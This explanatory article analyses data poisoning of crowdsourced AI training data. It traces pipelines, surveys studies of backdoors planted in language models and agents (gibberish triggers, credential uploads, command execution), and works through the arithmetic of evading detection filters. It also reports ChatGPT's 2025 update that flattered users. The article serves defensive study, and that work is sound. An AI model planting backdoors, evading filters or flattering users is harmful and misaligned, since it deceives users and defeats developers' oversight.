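# Crowdsourced training data and poisoning: what data cleaning and pipeline security can do

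## What crowdsourced training data is and how it can be poisoned

Crowdsourced training data is the text, images, labels and ratings that an AI developer collects from large numbers of people outside its own staff, most of whom it can't identify. It includes web pages, encyclopedia articles, datasets that strangers have posted online, the work of paid annotators, and the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that people give a chatbot. Large models depend on it because no company could write trillions of words itself. Data poisoning means planting or altering some of this data on purpose so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. The attacker often needs no password or access to the developer's computers, because they can contribute data the same way anyone else does.

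### How a comment and a rating reach a model

A pipeline is the series of steps between a source of data and a released model. Most companies keep the details of their pipelines private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, publishes its own. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate model versions from every stage of building a family of language models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) ran parts of the same pipeline on comments under web pages. Together, the two papers let a reader follow a document through most of the pipeline.

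Say the document is a comment under a news story, claiming that one make of car outlasts another. First, a crawler (a program that visits web pages and saves copies) collects the page, unless the site blocks crawlers. Developers seldom do all the crawling themselves. They start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies 97% of the documents available to the Olmo recipe. Extraction software then reduces the page to plain text, removing menus, boilerplate and sometimes the comments.

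Software then filters the pages. Simple rules drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language detector drops pages that are not in English, a small classifier scores the rest for quality, and a deduplication program removes copies. Labelling is automated too, with another classifier sorting each page into one of 24 topics.

The developer stores what remains as a pool and draws a training mix from it. For Olmo 3, the pool holds over 9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the mix about 6 trillion. The developer drops the web text with the worst quality scores and repeats the best up to seven times, so a planted page that scores well can appear in the mix several times. In pretraining, the model predicts each next token of the mix, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers after every batch of predictions. The comment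 changes those numbers only very slightly.

Human ratings enter later, during fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The company first trains the pretrained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then has the model answer prompts, scores the answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model towards the higher-scoring answers. To base a reward signal on human judgment, a developer may ask annotators to compare answers and train a second model to predict their preferences, or it may use the votes of ordinary users, as OpenAI did in an April 2025 update. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety checks, has experts try the model by hand, and shows it to a small number of users.

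### Who can change what

Web authors have the broadest access to training data and the least control over what gets included. They can write anything on their own pages and whatever the comment box allows on other people's, but they cannot choose which pages a crawler will save or a filter will drop. Wiki editors can reach a much smaller part of the data. Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo pretraining data. Developers value it more than that figure suggests, though, and the Olmo recipe includes the English edition as a separate source, after dropping entries of 25 words or fewer.

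Someone who uploads a whole dataset can change far more at once, because they decide what every example in it contains. Ettinger and colleagues took their program code from Stack-Edu, a collection that others had filtered from the code-sharing site GitHub, and many of their mathematical web pages from FineMath, another ready-made collection.

Paid annotators write model answers, attach labels and choose between responses. They produce far less data than the web does, so each item has more influence on the model. Users of a finished chatbot choose the prompt and the vote but don't write the answer. Even so, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, planted false facts in a test model using only prompts and votes.

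*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) distinguishes pretraining data, which anyone on the web can influence, from the data used in later stages, which requires access to some part of the pipeline. This fairly describes annotation work, but not user feedback that a developer trains on, because a person needs only an account to submit it.

### What poisoners aim at

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which the attacker controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. This control may be incomplete. For example, a malware author who submits a file to a shared threat database chooses the file, but antivirus software assigns its label.

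*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on attacking machine-learning systems back to 2004, when computer scientists showed that a few changes to an email's wording could get it past a spam filter. Those attacks did not change the filter itself. NIST dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, and spam filters were among the next systems attacked.

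Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a free filter that learns from mail already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. In their broader attack, they added spam filled with ordinary English words, so the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and held back legitimate mail. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, most users would have gained nothing from keeping the filter on. The 1% figure makes the attack look slightly more efficient than it was, because the added messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the whole original set.

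The same team also tested an attack meant to cause a targeted error, which is a wrong result on one chosen input. In their example, a contractor who wants a customer to miss a rival's bid sends the customer spam containing words the bid will probably use. The researchers added 300 attack messages to a 5,000-message inbox and assumed the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target message. The filter's classification changed for 60% of the targets.

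A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) put one into a neural-network spam filter. They added a joke verse to a tenth of the spam messages in the training set and relabelled those messages as legitimate. The filter then let through every test spam containing the verse, while its accuracy on ordinary mail stayed near 98%, about the same as an untouched filter's. Routine accuracy figures usually show general degradation, but they did not show this backdoor.

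An attacker can also bias a language model towards a claim or a brand, which requires neither a trigger nor an outright error. Graf and colleagues wrote short texts that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Citroën and Renault, and added small amounts of them to the pretraining data of small models. The models then gave higher probability to sentences that favoured the chosen company. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the bias, especially in the larger models. Such text is hard for any filter to catch because sincere customers write it too.

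### What poisoning is not

Poisoning differs from honest error in being deliberate, but the finished model may look the same either way. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, although nobody had attacked it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem, including a new signal from users' votes, which can favour agreeable answers. The distinction still matters for defence because attackers, unlike honest contributors, may study a filter and rewrite their data to get past it.

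Prompt injection hides instructions in content that a trained model reads during use, such as a web page or an email. It works because language models receive data and instructions through the same channel. Prompt injection doesn't change the model's parameters, whereas poisoning does and can affect everyone who uses the model. The same web page could do both if an AI agent reads it and a crawler later copies it for a training run.

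Data theft, unlike poisoning, means extracting information without adding any, for instance by making a model output private text from its training set.

### Why scattered mistakes wash out and coordinated ones do not

Training data is full of mistakes that nobody planted, and models cope with them surprisingly well. A toy version of SpamBayes makes the reason visible. The filter gives each word a score between 0, a sign of legitimate mail, and 1, a sign of spam. When the training set holds equal numbers of both, the raw score of a word is

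score = S / (S + H)

where S is the number of spam messages that contain the word and H the number of legitimate ones. Take 5,000 messages of each kind, and suppose "prize" occurs in 1,000 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones. Its score is 1,000/1,050, or 0.95. Now let careless labellers get one label in ten wrong, at random. A hundred of the spam messages with "prize" move to the wrong pile and five of the legitimate ones move the other way, so the counts become 905 and 145 and the score 0.86. The training set now has a thousand wrong labels in it, and "prize" still points clearly to spam.

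Put the honest labels back and add just ten messages, all containing the rare word "quillwort" and all labelled "not spam". No other message contains the word. SpamBayes treats thin evidence with caution by pulling the score towards a neutral starting value x:

adjusted score = (s × x + n × score) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how strong the pull is. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the score of "quillwort" falls from 0.5, the value for a word the filter has never met, to 0.045. A word such as "meeting" would need something like 1,000 legitimate messages against 50 spam ones to score as low. The attacker did it with 0.1% of the training set. The wrong labels on "prize" had hundreds of correct ones to contend with, but only the attacker supplied any evidence about "quillwort", so there was nothing to average it out. (The real filter combines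 the scores of many words, and one word might lose to the rest of the message. A planted phrase would lose less often.)

Averaging of this kind can work even when random labels far outnumber correct ones. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) reports that networks trained to recognise handwritten digits stayed above 90% accuracy with 100 randomly labelled examples added for every correctly labelled one. Of the 101 labels per image, about 11 are correct, including ten that are correct by chance, while each of the nine wrong digits gets about ten. The correct digit therefore has about one more label than any other, and the effects of the wrong labels on training roughly cancel. Noisier data requires more clean labels. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels with 10 random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with 50.

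In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that certain neural networks approach the best achievable accuracy as the data grows, provided that wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes and the right label is still the most common one. If there are K classes and each label has a probability p of being wrong, the right label is the most common when 1 − p > p/(K − 1), or p < (K − 1)/K. This limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten, so the digit experiment, with about 90 wrong labels in 101, was just below the limit.

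All of this depends on the errors being spread out. Rolnick and colleagues explicitly assume that the bad labels come from a random process, not an adversary. A poisoner concentrates the errors where clean examples are scarce. This helps explain how, in an earlier experiment that Graf and colleagues cite, as few as 250 documents could plant a backdoor in a language model.

### The basic measures

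A filter's detection rate is the share of poisoned examples that it catches. If a dataset contains 200 poisoned messages and the filter flags 150 of them, the rate is 75%. Its false-positive rate is the share of clean examples that it wrongly flags. If it flags 50 of 10,000 clean messages, the rate is 0.5%. Judging a filter requires both rates, because a filter can reach a 100% detection rate by flagging everything.

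The attack success rate measures how often a model shows the planted behaviour when tested for it. If 95 of 100 spam messages with the trigger reach the inbox, the rate is 95%. It should be compared with a baseline, the rate for a model with no backdoor. In the experiment by Roychoudhury and Veldanda, filters with no backdoor let through 12% of the spam with the joke verse and 25% of the spam with a second trigger, a quotation.

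A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing any bit of the file changes the hash. For example, the hash function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. A developer who downloads a dataset can compute its hash and compare it with the one the publisher announced. A match shows that the downloaded file is identical to the published one, but it isn't evidence that the people who wrote the examples were honest.

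## Why checks made for software do not carry over to datasets

Hashes came to machine learning from software distribution, where they are one protection among many. Programmers also review one another's code, keep a history of every change, test programs against a specification, scan files for known malware, monitor running systems and patch the faults they find. AI developers can do some of this for training data too. But ordinary computer security relies largely on passwords, firewalls and access controls to keep outsiders out, while dataset makers often take data from outsiders, as Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) observe in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*.

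### Review and version history

In code review, a second programmer reads a proposed change before it becomes part of the program. The reviewer sees the lines that differ from the current version, often a few dozen, and can usually work out what they will do. A line that sends passwords to an unknown address is suspicious no matter who wrote it. The reviewer can question the author and refuse the change.

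The counterpart of code review for data would be people reading examples before training. If a token is three-quarters of a word, and a reader manages 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year, reading the 9-trillion-token Olmo 3 pool once would take about 225,000 years of work. Few people read a large program in full either. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a Georgetown University policy brief, puts TensorFlow, a popular machine-learning library, at 2.5 million lines. But a library grows by small changes, and in a well-run project somebody reads each one as it arrives. A web crawl arrives in bulk, from authors who never submitted anything to the developer.

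More reviewers would not solve this, because an example's effect on a model is often invisible in the example. Lohn describes an experiment in which researchers altered pictures of frogs so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. Every label was correct, yet a model trained on the pictures mistook planes for frogs. Goldblum and colleagues explain that a network sorts pictures by an internal summary of each one, and a tiny change to the pixels can change that summary a lot. The network therefore trains on what resembles a plane labeled "frog", even though a reviewer still sees a frog.

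Sometimes the harm comes from many items together rather than from any one of them, as with Graf and colleagues' pro-Citroën texts. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) made models favour the United Kingdom by training them on short, ordinary answers. One answer only converts 15 degrees Celsius to 59 Fahrenheit, and a reviewer who accepts or rejects items one at a time would have no reason to reject it.

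Version history carries over to datasets more easily. A version-control system such as Git records each change to a program, with the date, an account name, and the text before and after. If one of a thousand changes introduced a fault, programmers can find it by testing the middle version, ruling out half the changes, and repeating. Ten tests are enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Developers can also store versions of a dataset and list what was added or removed between any two. But the search takes far more computation, because each test means training a model on that version of the dataset, so ten tests require ten training runs. Small models take less computation to train, but they may not show the same fault as a large one.

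The recorded history also starts only when the developer copies the data, so it may not show who wrote a comment on a news site or what the page looked like a week before the crawl. Even where a full history exists, dataset makers do not always use it. *Cracks in The Stack* (2025) examined Stack v2, the largest open dataset of program code, and found that many of its files were old versions with bugs that programmers had since fixed.

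### Tests, scanners and monitoring

A specification states what a program must do, precisely enough to test. A sorting function, for example, must return the same items it received, arranged in order. Given 3, 1, 2, it should return 1, 2, 3, and any other answer is a bug. Dataset makers can specify the form of a training example in the same way, such as by requiring text to be in English or a picture to have one label from a fixed list. Software can then check millions of examples against these rules.

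However, nobody has a specification of a correct training example. Useful training text includes novels, jokes, outdated science and arguments about cars. A rule that admitted only true statements would discard much of this text and still admit the temperature conversion.

Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) point out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that tests of a finished model cover only specific cases. Ordinary software tests have the same limit, but programmers can make up for it by reading the code. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and people cannot read those as instructions. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition lock with a backdoor that admits anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. To find the backdoor, a tester would have to try that piece or something very like it. A text trigger of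 three words drawn from 10,000 common ones could be any of a trillion phrases.

Software can hide triggers too. Lohn recounts how attackers wrote a secret password into Juniper Networks' firewall software, where it went unnoticed for two years because it looked like debugging code. But a suspicious programmer could find the password by reading the code, without guessing it first.

Malware scanners look for signatures, which are patterns that analysts have taken from known malicious files. This works because attackers reuse code. A developer could likewise keep a list of known poisoned documents and trigger phrases. The list would catch copies, but a poisoner can easily evade it by rewording the text. Malware authors also disguise their code, but the code must still do something harmful when it runs, and a scanner can watch for that too. A dataset can't be checked this way because its text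 doesn't run.

Conventional scanning still has a use. Goldblum and colleagues mention possible malware inside files of ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled pictures, and a scanner might catch it. But such malware would threaten the computer that opens the file and would not affect what a model learns from the picture.

Security staff also monitor running programs for strange network connections, crashes or heavy processor use. This monitoring relies on malicious code doing extra work. A poisoned language model does the same kind of arithmetic whether it recommends a Citroën or a Renault, so the evidence of poisoning is in its answer, which reads like ordinary advice.

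Monitoring works better where a developer stores the data. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, guidance from a non-profit organisation for software security, recommends logging changes to training data and looking for suspicious ones, such as edits outside office hours. This monitoring may expose an intruder, but it will not expose a web author whose page the crawler collected in the normal way.

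### Why developers cannot simply patch a model

When programmers find a malicious line, they delete it and release a new version. A training example is not stored in any one place in a model. Training on it shifts many weights slightly, and later examples shift the same weights again, so the finished model holds only the combined result. Good software is also divided into parts with separate jobs, which helps programmers trace a fault. Hendrycks and colleagues note that learned models lack this structure and that short patches cannot make them free of errors.

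*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI-written software, says that nobody can check a model's weights entry by entry or roll them back to a clean state. The second claim needs a qualification, because developers who save copies of a model during training can return to an earlier one. That copy is clean only if it was saved before the model trained on any poisoned data, and returning to it discards all later training.

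The most dependable remedy is to remove the poisoned examples and retrain from scratch. This is often impractical for a large model, and it requires the developer to find nearly all the poison. Schoepf (2024), in *Potion*, warns that any poison left in the data can put the trigger back into the new model. In experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, where the attacker had manipulated 1% of the training set, retraining failed to remove the harm even when the defender had identified 80% of the manipulated examples. At those rates, a set of a million examples would still contain 2,000 poisoned ones.

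Machine unlearning is an alternative to retraining that takes less computation. It adjusts the weights of a trained model so that the model behaves as if it had never seen certain examples. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods on image and language models. None of the eight could undo every kind of attack, even when given a complete list of the poisoned examples, which a real defender would rarely have.

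Not all the results are bad. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, one method removed a simple backdoor when the defender knew only 10% of the manipulated examples. It weakens the weights that matter most to those examples, and if all the poisoned examples share a trigger, the same weights probably matter to the rest. Retraining without the known examples lacks this advantage because the other poisoned examples stay in the training data.

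Further training on clean data may also gradually remove a backdoor. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) suggests that this happens in some settings, but calls the evidence inconclusive on whether backdoors survive later training stages. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, put six backdoors into each of two small language models and then fine-tuned the models on clean examples. On average, the backdoors still worked on 69% of triggered prompts in one model and 65% in the other.

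Their own method, NEEDLE, comes much closer to a patch. It compares the model's internal activity, averaged over many responses, with and without the trigger in the prompt. The difference, after some adjustment and scaling to length 1, is a direction b that represents the backdoor. In its simplest form, the edit to a matrix of weights W is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW)

Multiplying both sides by bᵀ gives bᵀW′ = 0, because bᵀb = 1. The edited matrix can therefore no longer add anything to the model's activity in the direction b.

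The backdoor direction overlapped with directions that the model uses to refuse dangerous requests, so this simple edit raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points in one test. The full method protects four refusal directions, which reduced the rise to about 6 points. Average attack success fell from over 99% to 1.7% in one model and 5% in the other, with little loss of ability.

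A targeted repair is possible, at least for backdoors that fine-tuning has put into small models, but the defender must already know the trigger. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides about 800 backdoored models so that researchers can test whether a defender can recover an unknown trigger from the weights. A general bias towards one car maker would be even harder to remove this way, because it has no trigger and so the defender has no pair of prompts to compare.

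### A malicious library and a false paragraph

The XZ Utils case of 2024 shows how people discover and undo an attack on software. XZ Utils is a free compression package that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan worked on it for more than two years, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the lead maintainer to share control. Jia Tan eventually gained the authority to publish releases. Two releases, which Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) dates to late February and 9 March, contained a backdoor. It could let anyone with a secret key control affected computers through SSH, the standard program for remote login.

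Andres Freund, a software engineer, found a backdoor in xz after noticing that logins on a test system had become slow and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In one measurement, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He published his findings in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) on 29 March, about a month after the first compromised release. Most of the malicious code was in the public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that activated it was only in the packaged release files, so a reviewer of the visible source would not have seen it. Linux distributors returned to an older version, in some cases within hours. In August 2025, the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in at least 35 ready-made system images on a public download site.

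Suppose someone adds a paragraph to a hobbyist's website that falsely says a certain brand of brake fluid never needs changing. A month later, a crawler copies the page. The site's owner or a knowledgeable reader could notice the error before then, but neither has any reason to think about AI training. The paragraph passes the developer's automatic filters, and training runs at its normal speed.

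The next person who could notice is a user, perhaps a year later, who asks the finished model about brake fluid and happens to know the answer. That user will probably take the reply for one of the model's ordinary mistakes. Even if the user reports it, the developer has no slow login to investigate and no direct route from the reply to the paragraph. (One paragraph will often have no effect at all, unless few honest pages cover the subject.)

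The repair is also harder. The site's owner can delete the paragraph in a minute, but the crawler's copy remains, as do any datasets made from the crawl and any models trained on them. Software companies can trace a bad library through a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a product. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of AI systems for programming, finds no widely adopted equivalent for their training data. A developer who finds every copy of the paragraph can keep it out of the next model, but must retrain the current one, try to edit it, or filter its answers.

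### Which protections do carry over

The xz case also supports the opposing argument, that software is no safer than data in this respect. Strangers write open-source software too, and one with a good reputation got past review by becoming a maintainer. Freund discovered the backdoor partly by luck. Lohn gives the earlier example of event-stream, a library with two million downloads a week. Its tired author handed it to a volunteer, who soon changed the code to steal Bitcoin. Code written in good faith isn't reliably checked either. The Heartbleed flaw, an accidental error in a widely used encryption library, exposed private data for years, and at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable when its discoverers announced it in 2014.

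These cases are good reasons not to treat code review as a standard that data has merely failed to reach. But Jia Tan and the event-stream volunteer each had to gain a maintainer's trust, which took Jia Tan years, while the author of the brake-fluid paragraph only needed a way to edit one web page. Wikipedia and some curated datasets are closer to open-source projects, because other people can inspect and reverse contributions to them.

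Controls on stored data carry over well from software to datasets. OWASP recommends giving each worker only the access they need, keeping versions, checking hashes and signatures, and separating the computers that collect data from those that process it and train on it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* also calls for developers to sign training data and weights, as software makers sign their builds. Data needs more protection than code in one respect, because AI developers need the real data in their development environment, whereas ordinary programmers can often work with made-up data and leave the real records in the live system.

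Programmers can rebuild a program from its source and compare the result with the published file, which helps them find code that someone added in between. This check works poorly for AI models, even though it compares files without interpreting their contents. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) lists non-determinism among the reasons why conventional supply-chain defences fall short for AI. Two training runs on the same data can produce different weights, so a mismatch does not necessarily mean that anyone tampered with the model.

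The analogy with software therefore holds best between the moment a developer receives the data and the moment training begins. The developer can then control who changes a dataset, detect tampering, and easily go back to an earlier version. The brake-fluid paragraph was already false when the developer received it, and a perfect record of its storage would only help preserve the error. Once the model has trained on the paragraph, deleting it from the dataset does not remove what the model learned. To keep such text out of training, developers have to judge its content beforehand, without a specification to check it against and without reading most of the dataset.

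## How little poison is enough and what that demands of a filter

The less poison an attacker needs, the better that judgment has to be. An experiment from October 2025 suggests that the amount needed is not a fixed share of the training data, at least for simple backdoors. Researchers used to state it as a share, often 0.1%. If that were right, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and a fixed share of it soon becomes more than anyone could plant. In the 6-trillion-token Olmo 3 mix, 0.1% would be 6 billion tokens, or about 50,000 novels.

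### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Thirty-six of them trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the larger models trained on far more clean text. The other 36, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount. The training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each one at random positions and ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, training-set size and poison count three times.

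Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the output was visibly damaged.

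At every model size, the increase exceeded 200 with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. For the smallest, trained on the usual amount of text, they made up 0.0035%. The same number of documents was enough for both models, although the share of poison differed by a factor of more than 20.

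Anthropic's account of the experiment also plots the effect against the number of poisoned documents a model had been trained on so far. The effect stayed small for roughly the first 100 documents, then rose steeply between about 100 and 200 in the larger models and between 150 and 250 in the smallest. This looks like a threshold. If so, a filter can stop such an attack by removing just enough poisoned documents to keep the model below it.

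Full training runs are expensive, so Souly and colleagues tested variations by resuming the training of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters. This time the trigger switched the output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because a model needs a certain number of successive adjustments to learn the behaviour, and each batch provides only one.

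The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Whether the attack succeeded depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, even as the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The German backdoor passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned examples at every dataset size in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the team trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In the 1,000-example set, a sixteenfold increase in the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model, cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

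The "near" in "near-constant" refers to a slight dependence on dataset size. For the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the team fitted the formula

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^p)

where n is the size of the dataset and p the number of poisoned examples. As p grows, the exponent 0.9^p approaches zero and the success rate approaches 1. A larger n works against the attacker, but weakly. For an 80% success rate, the formula requires only about a sixth more poisoned examples in a dataset of 100,000 than in one of 1,000. Other formulas could fit the same points, as the team acknowledges. Its formula for the Pythia runs doesn't depend on n at all.

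Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, their success rate fell slowly over more than a thousand further steps, at a pace that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison. In Llama, when all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards cut the success rate to nearly zero. These results don't establish whether a backdoor would survive all of a developer's later training.

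### Harder behaviours need more poison

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant, and the largest model tested was trained on less than a twentieth of the amount of text in the Olmo 3 mix. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that such a result does not prove 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data. Anthropic also says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. In 2026, two groups tried to plant harder behaviours, though in small models.

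In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter agent to upload the user's credentials, alongside its normal work, once the system date reached a chosen year. They varied the numbers of poisoned and clean conversations independently over 161 training runs, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached that threshold, even when nearly half of the training set was poisoned. Successful installation became common from about 1,000. Near this boundary, the outcome depended on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of poisoned and clean examples but different random seeds had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

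This supports the claim that number matters more than share, but with a threshold several times higher than for gibberish. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a far higher one. The planted behaviour was to run a command that downloads and executes the attacker's program, and the researchers tested for it after clean fine-tuning had turned the pretrained models into agents. With 250 documents, success was zero in models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. With 2,500 it stayed below 2%. With about 500,000 documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, it reached 92.7% in the largest model when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, and 10.5% when it was a rare string of characters. (A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. On single attempts, the 92.7% falls to 50.9%.)

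The gap between 250 documents and half a million has at least two possible causes. The behaviour was harder to teach, and the clean fine-tuning may have erased what a smaller dose had taught. The results also don't show that success depended on the poison's share of the training data. With a rare-string trigger, 50,000 documents made up a steadily smaller share as the three models grew, but the final success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8%, from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from a single run, so they mostly show how noisy such measurements are. A developer therefore cannot assume that every model tolerates 250 poisoned documents, or any other published number.

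### Why clean data often fails to dilute the poison

The "quillwort" example suggests an explanation. As with that word, a billion more documents without a rare trigger phrase provide no evidence against what the model learned about it from the poison. Hilel and colleagues similarly propose that, in training on user feedback, clean ratings do not cancel the poison because they mostly concern other subjects and push the weights in unrelated directions. In their test, false headlines still succeeded 73% of the time when clean examples outnumbered poisoned ones by 100 to 1.

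*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) exactly solves a model of a single artificial neuron to find how strong a trigger must be when only a share π of the data is poisoned. If the neuron cannot learn new features of the data, the required strength grows as π^(−1/2), so a hundredfold smaller share requires a tenfold stronger trigger. With feature learning, it grows as π^(−1/4), and the same reduction requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. Feature learning gave the attacker the same advantage in small image classifiers. The theory explains why diluting the poison hinders an attacker only a little, but not why dilution would have no effect, since the required strength still rises.

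Adding clean data can help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists made for other users to the training data, the resulting model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English.

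In the poisoned lists, the name and the task of continuing a number sequence always appear together, so training can link the German habit to either one. The clean lists show the task without the habit, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple regression model. When the clean examples closely match the poisoned ones, the fraction L of the habit that carries over to prompts with the trigger is

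L = 1 / (1 + c/P + c/(a + C))

where P is the number of poisoned examples and C the number of clean ones. The constants a and c represent the pull of training towards the original model. With the values they chose for illustration, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or 3%. Adding 100,000 clean lists shrinks the last term from 30 to 0.015 and raises L to 76%. With still more clean data L can only approach 1/(1 + c/P), a ceiling set by the number of poisoned examples. For 250 of them it would be 14%. In the actual experiment, the habit appeared from about 500 poisoned lists.

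Clarke and colleagues offer the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and they tested only small models on data they had made themselves. Unrelated clean data had no such effect on the number lists. Still, the result is a problem for a developer who wants to test a suspect batch by training a small model on it alone. That model may behave normally, but the same batch may plant a backdoor when it is combined with the rest of the dataset.

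### The arithmetic of detection

If 250 of a billion documents are poisoned, a filter with a 90% detection rate and a 0.1% false-positive rate would catch 225 of them and miss 25. It would also flag about a million clean documents, so only about one in 4,400 flagged documents would be poisoned.

Discarding everything the filter flags would remove 0.1% of the data. The developer can accept that loss, although it may be more serious if the false alarms cluster in one kind of text. Reading the roughly one million flagged documents at a minute each would take one person over 16,000 hours, or about eight years of work, and the reader would still miss any poison that looks ordinary. The developer also can't infer from the number of flagged documents whether an attack took place, because the filter would flag about that many even if nobody had planted anything.

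The number of poisoned documents that get through is

survivors = planted × (1 − detection rate)

A filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents would have defeated the gibberish attack, because only 25 of the 250 planted documents would have survived, and the attack failed even with 100. But an attacker who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents so that 250 survive. Those 2,500 would still be only 0.00025% of a collection of one billion documents.

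The same formula gives the detection rate that a developer needs. To leave no more than 100 survivors, the rate must be at least 1 − 100/planted:

| Documents planted | Survivors at a 90% detection rate | Rate needed to leave 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 250 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 2,500 | 99.6% |

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* concludes that filters need near-perfect recall, meaning they must detect almost all of the poison. That is true if the attacker can plant far more poison than the behaviour requires. But an imperfect filter can still greatly reduce the attack's success when the behaviour requires a lot of poison. In the paper's runs with a rare-string trigger, cutting the poison in the largest model's training data from about 500,000 documents to 50,000, as a filter with 90% recall would, lowered the success rate from 20% to 0.8%.

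The number of documents an attacker can plant therefore matters as much as how well the filter works. Anthropic argues that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting text they control into a training set, and less by the exact number of examples. Anything that makes planting harder also reduces the detection rate a filter needs, while repeating documents in training raises it. The Olmo recipe repeats its best-scoring pages up to seven times, so 25 poisoned pages that survive filtering could appear 175 times in total. If repeats affect a model as much as new documents do, a number of surviving pages that would otherwise be safe may not be.

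If two filters each miss 10% of poisoned documents and their mistakes are independent, the first lets through 250 of 2,500 and the second lets through 25 of those. The second filter may catch almost nothing that the first missed if both look for the same signs.

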